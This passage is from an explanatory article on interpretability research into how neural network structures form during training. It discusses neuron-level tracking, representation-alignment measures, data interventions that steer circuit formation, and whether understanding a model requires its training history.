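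The closest evidence on following neurons over time comes from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning reuses functions from the original training. But this comparison starts from a trained model. At step 0, a neuron can be identified by its number but has no learned function, and its function may change several times before it settles.

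### The case against neurons

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the figure a rough guide. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons really have several unrelated functions.

A model may also need too many neurons for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each of those neurons could still be legible, but explaining one prediction in the largest model would mean interpreting far more of them.

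The same study suggests that routers make some neurons look simpler than they are. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will seem to specialise in chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which routing depends less on a token's identity.

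Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, assume that neurons mix concepts. Without running the model, they search a neuron's weights for directions that strongly favour a small set of words, to try to split the neuron into more coherent parts. If following formation requires tracking these parts, a neuron's number is no longer enough to identify the unit being followed.

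Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise the most direct objection in *Position*, an ICML paper. They cite a 2024 study, also led by Curt Tigges, that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The neurons involved changed considerably, while the general mechanism stayed the same. A researcher who followed one neuron could therefore see its function disappear when another neuron had taken it over.

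Following only MLP neurons would also leave out attention. The two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues watched induction heads form has no MLPs, so following neurons would miss its whole hierarchy. Attention heads have fixed indices too, but they pass information to each other through the residual stream, where individual coordinates don't necessarily mean anything. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

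The most practical choice may therefore be to follow neurons and attention heads by index, and to use crosscoders only for the residual stream at a few important layers. Researchers could follow thousands of neurons accurately this way and still not know which of them training is shaping as a group. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the main unsolved problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins.

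### A measure that works during the first run

Many of the measures in earlier sections, such as similarity to the last checkpoint or the frequencies in the addition network, depend on the finished model. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) proposes relations that researchers can check at any step using only the current network.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input activation h₁ by weights W to produce h₂. Let g₁ and g₂ be the changes in these activations that would lower the loss fastest. H₁ is the average of h₁h₁ᵀ over many inputs, which records how strongly the activations vary in each direction. G₁ is the same average for g₁, and H₂ and G₂ are the versions for the layer's output. The hypothesis is that training makes these tables proportional to each other and to a table built from the weights:

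| Relation | At the layer's input | At its output |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | H₁ ∝ G₁ | H₂ ∝ G₂ |
| Activations and weights | H₁ ∝ WᵀW | H₂ ∝ WWᵀ |
| Gradients and weights | G₁ ∝ WᵀW | G₂ ∝ WWᵀ |

The first row means that activations vary most in the directions that affect the loss most. This happens because noise in the gradient updates spreads the activations out, while weight decay shrinks them. When these two effects balance, the activations' spread in each direction matches the gradients' spread. If any two relations in a column hold, so does the third.

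Ziyin and colleagues measure each relation by its alignment, the correlation between the entries of the two tables. Suppose a layer has two independent units whose activations have variances of 4 and 1. If their gradients have variances of 8 and 2, the alignment is 1. If the gradients have variances of 1 and 4, the alignment is 0.16. A layer whose units and gradients all varied equally and independently would also have an alignment of 1, so this measure should also be compared with its value in an untrained network.

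In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the alignment in the last layers passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In a six-layer transformer with 100 million weights, the activations and gradients of attention heads were clearly more aligned than a random baseline of about 0.14. But the first two layers followed a different pattern. The activations' spread grew roughly as the cube of the gradients' spread in layer 1 and as the square in layer 2.

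The relations hold better in later layers and with stronger weight decay. They were weak in the convolutional layers of another ResNet-18, and the theory covers only fully connected layers. It also assumes that the averages have stopped changing, so it describes the end of training better than the beginning. Researchers could still use the alignment during a first run to see which layers are becoming organised, though not what features those layers are forming. This would require a forward and backward pass on some sample text.

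### Testing causes by retraining

Testing causes by altering training takes more computation the longer researchers continue each altered run. For Pythia-1B, starting altered runs at 100 different steps and training each for 500 steps would take about 35% as much computation as the original run. If the 100 starting points were evenly spaced and each run continued to the end of training, the total would be about 50 times the original.

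In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) set a harder test than explaining a change after it happens. They choose a change in the network's internal structure, calculate which training data should produce it, and train new models on that data.

The calculation uses susceptibilities, which estimate how a small change in the data affects a measurement of the network's structure. Suppose adding one unit of repeated phrases to the data would raise measurement A by 2 and measurement B by 1, while adding one unit of word endings would raise both by 1. To raise A by 1 without changing B, we add one unit of repeated phrases and remove one unit of word endings. A then changes by 2 − 1 = 1, and B by 1 − 1 = 0. With many kinds of data, several mixtures may work, and the method picks the one that changes the data least.

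The first experiment used the three-million-weight language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on tokens linked to the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training, and trained four models with each factor. A factor of 0 almost completely prevented induction heads from forming. Factors of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and more strongly, and models trained with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

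This result isn't very surprising, because a model is unlikely to learn to predict repeated phrases if training doesn't reward it for doing so. In the more demanding second experiment, small transformers had to decide whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training data also fitted a simpler rule, that the numbers of opening and closing brackets must be equal. Wang and Murfet left sequences such as "))((" out of training and used them as the test, because a model that had learned nesting would reject them and a model that only counted would accept them.

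They then looked for training examples that would make one rule more complex than the other, as measured by the LLC. Both rules gave the same answer for every added example. One kind was correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets, as in "(())))". The other kind had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the test sequences |
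|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With more "almost nested" examples | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" examples | 50% |

With the "almost nested" examples, all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" examples produced more models that learned nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet had expected these examples to do this by raising the LLC of the counting rule, but the examples lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting. The prediction may have been wrong because the calculation behind it assumes very small changes to the data.

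The method predicted the direction of both changes but misjudged how one of them would happen. If Wang and Murfet had measured only accuracy, they would have missed the error. The method also can't yet steer a first training run, because they had to measure susceptibilities in models that had already learned each rule. They plan a version that adjusts the data during training.

### Does understanding a model require its history?

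Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI should let developers predict what training will produce, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to give chosen properties. Developers can already forecast a model's loss from its size and the computation used to train it, but they are much less successful at forecasting particular abilities or biases. In one study of memorisation, partly trained versions of a large model were better than smaller finished models at predicting which passages it would memorise. Developers could use such a forecast to change the data before training ends.

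Naomi Saphra, a co-author of that paper, compares the study of neural networks to evolutionary biology in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Her main example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming, even though the neurons look essential. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that found that these neurons form early in training and remain after the network no longer needs them.

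Switching off such a neuron in a finished network may not reveal this. The network might get worse because other parts have come to depend on the neuron, even if a network trained without it would have done better. Saphra instead proposes checking whether a structure and an ability appear together during training, and whether they are correlated across many runs. In one kind of language model, an internal structure for syntax appeared just before a rapid improvement in grammar. When researchers altered the timing of the structure's appearance, the improvement in grammar changed too.

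The best counterargument is that two networks with the same design and weights compute the same thing, however they were trained. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which people can reverse engineer without seeing its earlier versions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

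In practice, developers also have to decide whether a model is safe to release long before anyone can explain its whole training run. Shone and Dunlap used neurons in finished models to detect harmful text, steer behaviour and help auditors find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden. Some of this work compared a model with its version before fine-tuning, but none of it required a record of the original training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such measures are often necessary but argue that fixing models after training leaves the causes of many failures in place.

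Much of the disagreement is about which question to answer. In principle, studying a finished network is enough to explain how it produces an output. It isn't enough to tell whether the next training run will produce the same mechanism, or whether different data would have prevented it. In Saphra's example, a particular network may rely on its cat neurons even though training could have produced a network without them. Someone auditing that network needs to know that it relies on those neurons, while someone deciding how to train its successor needs to know that they didn't have to form.

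Outside researchers often can't study the second question in the largest models. Saphra says that even companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share its checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.
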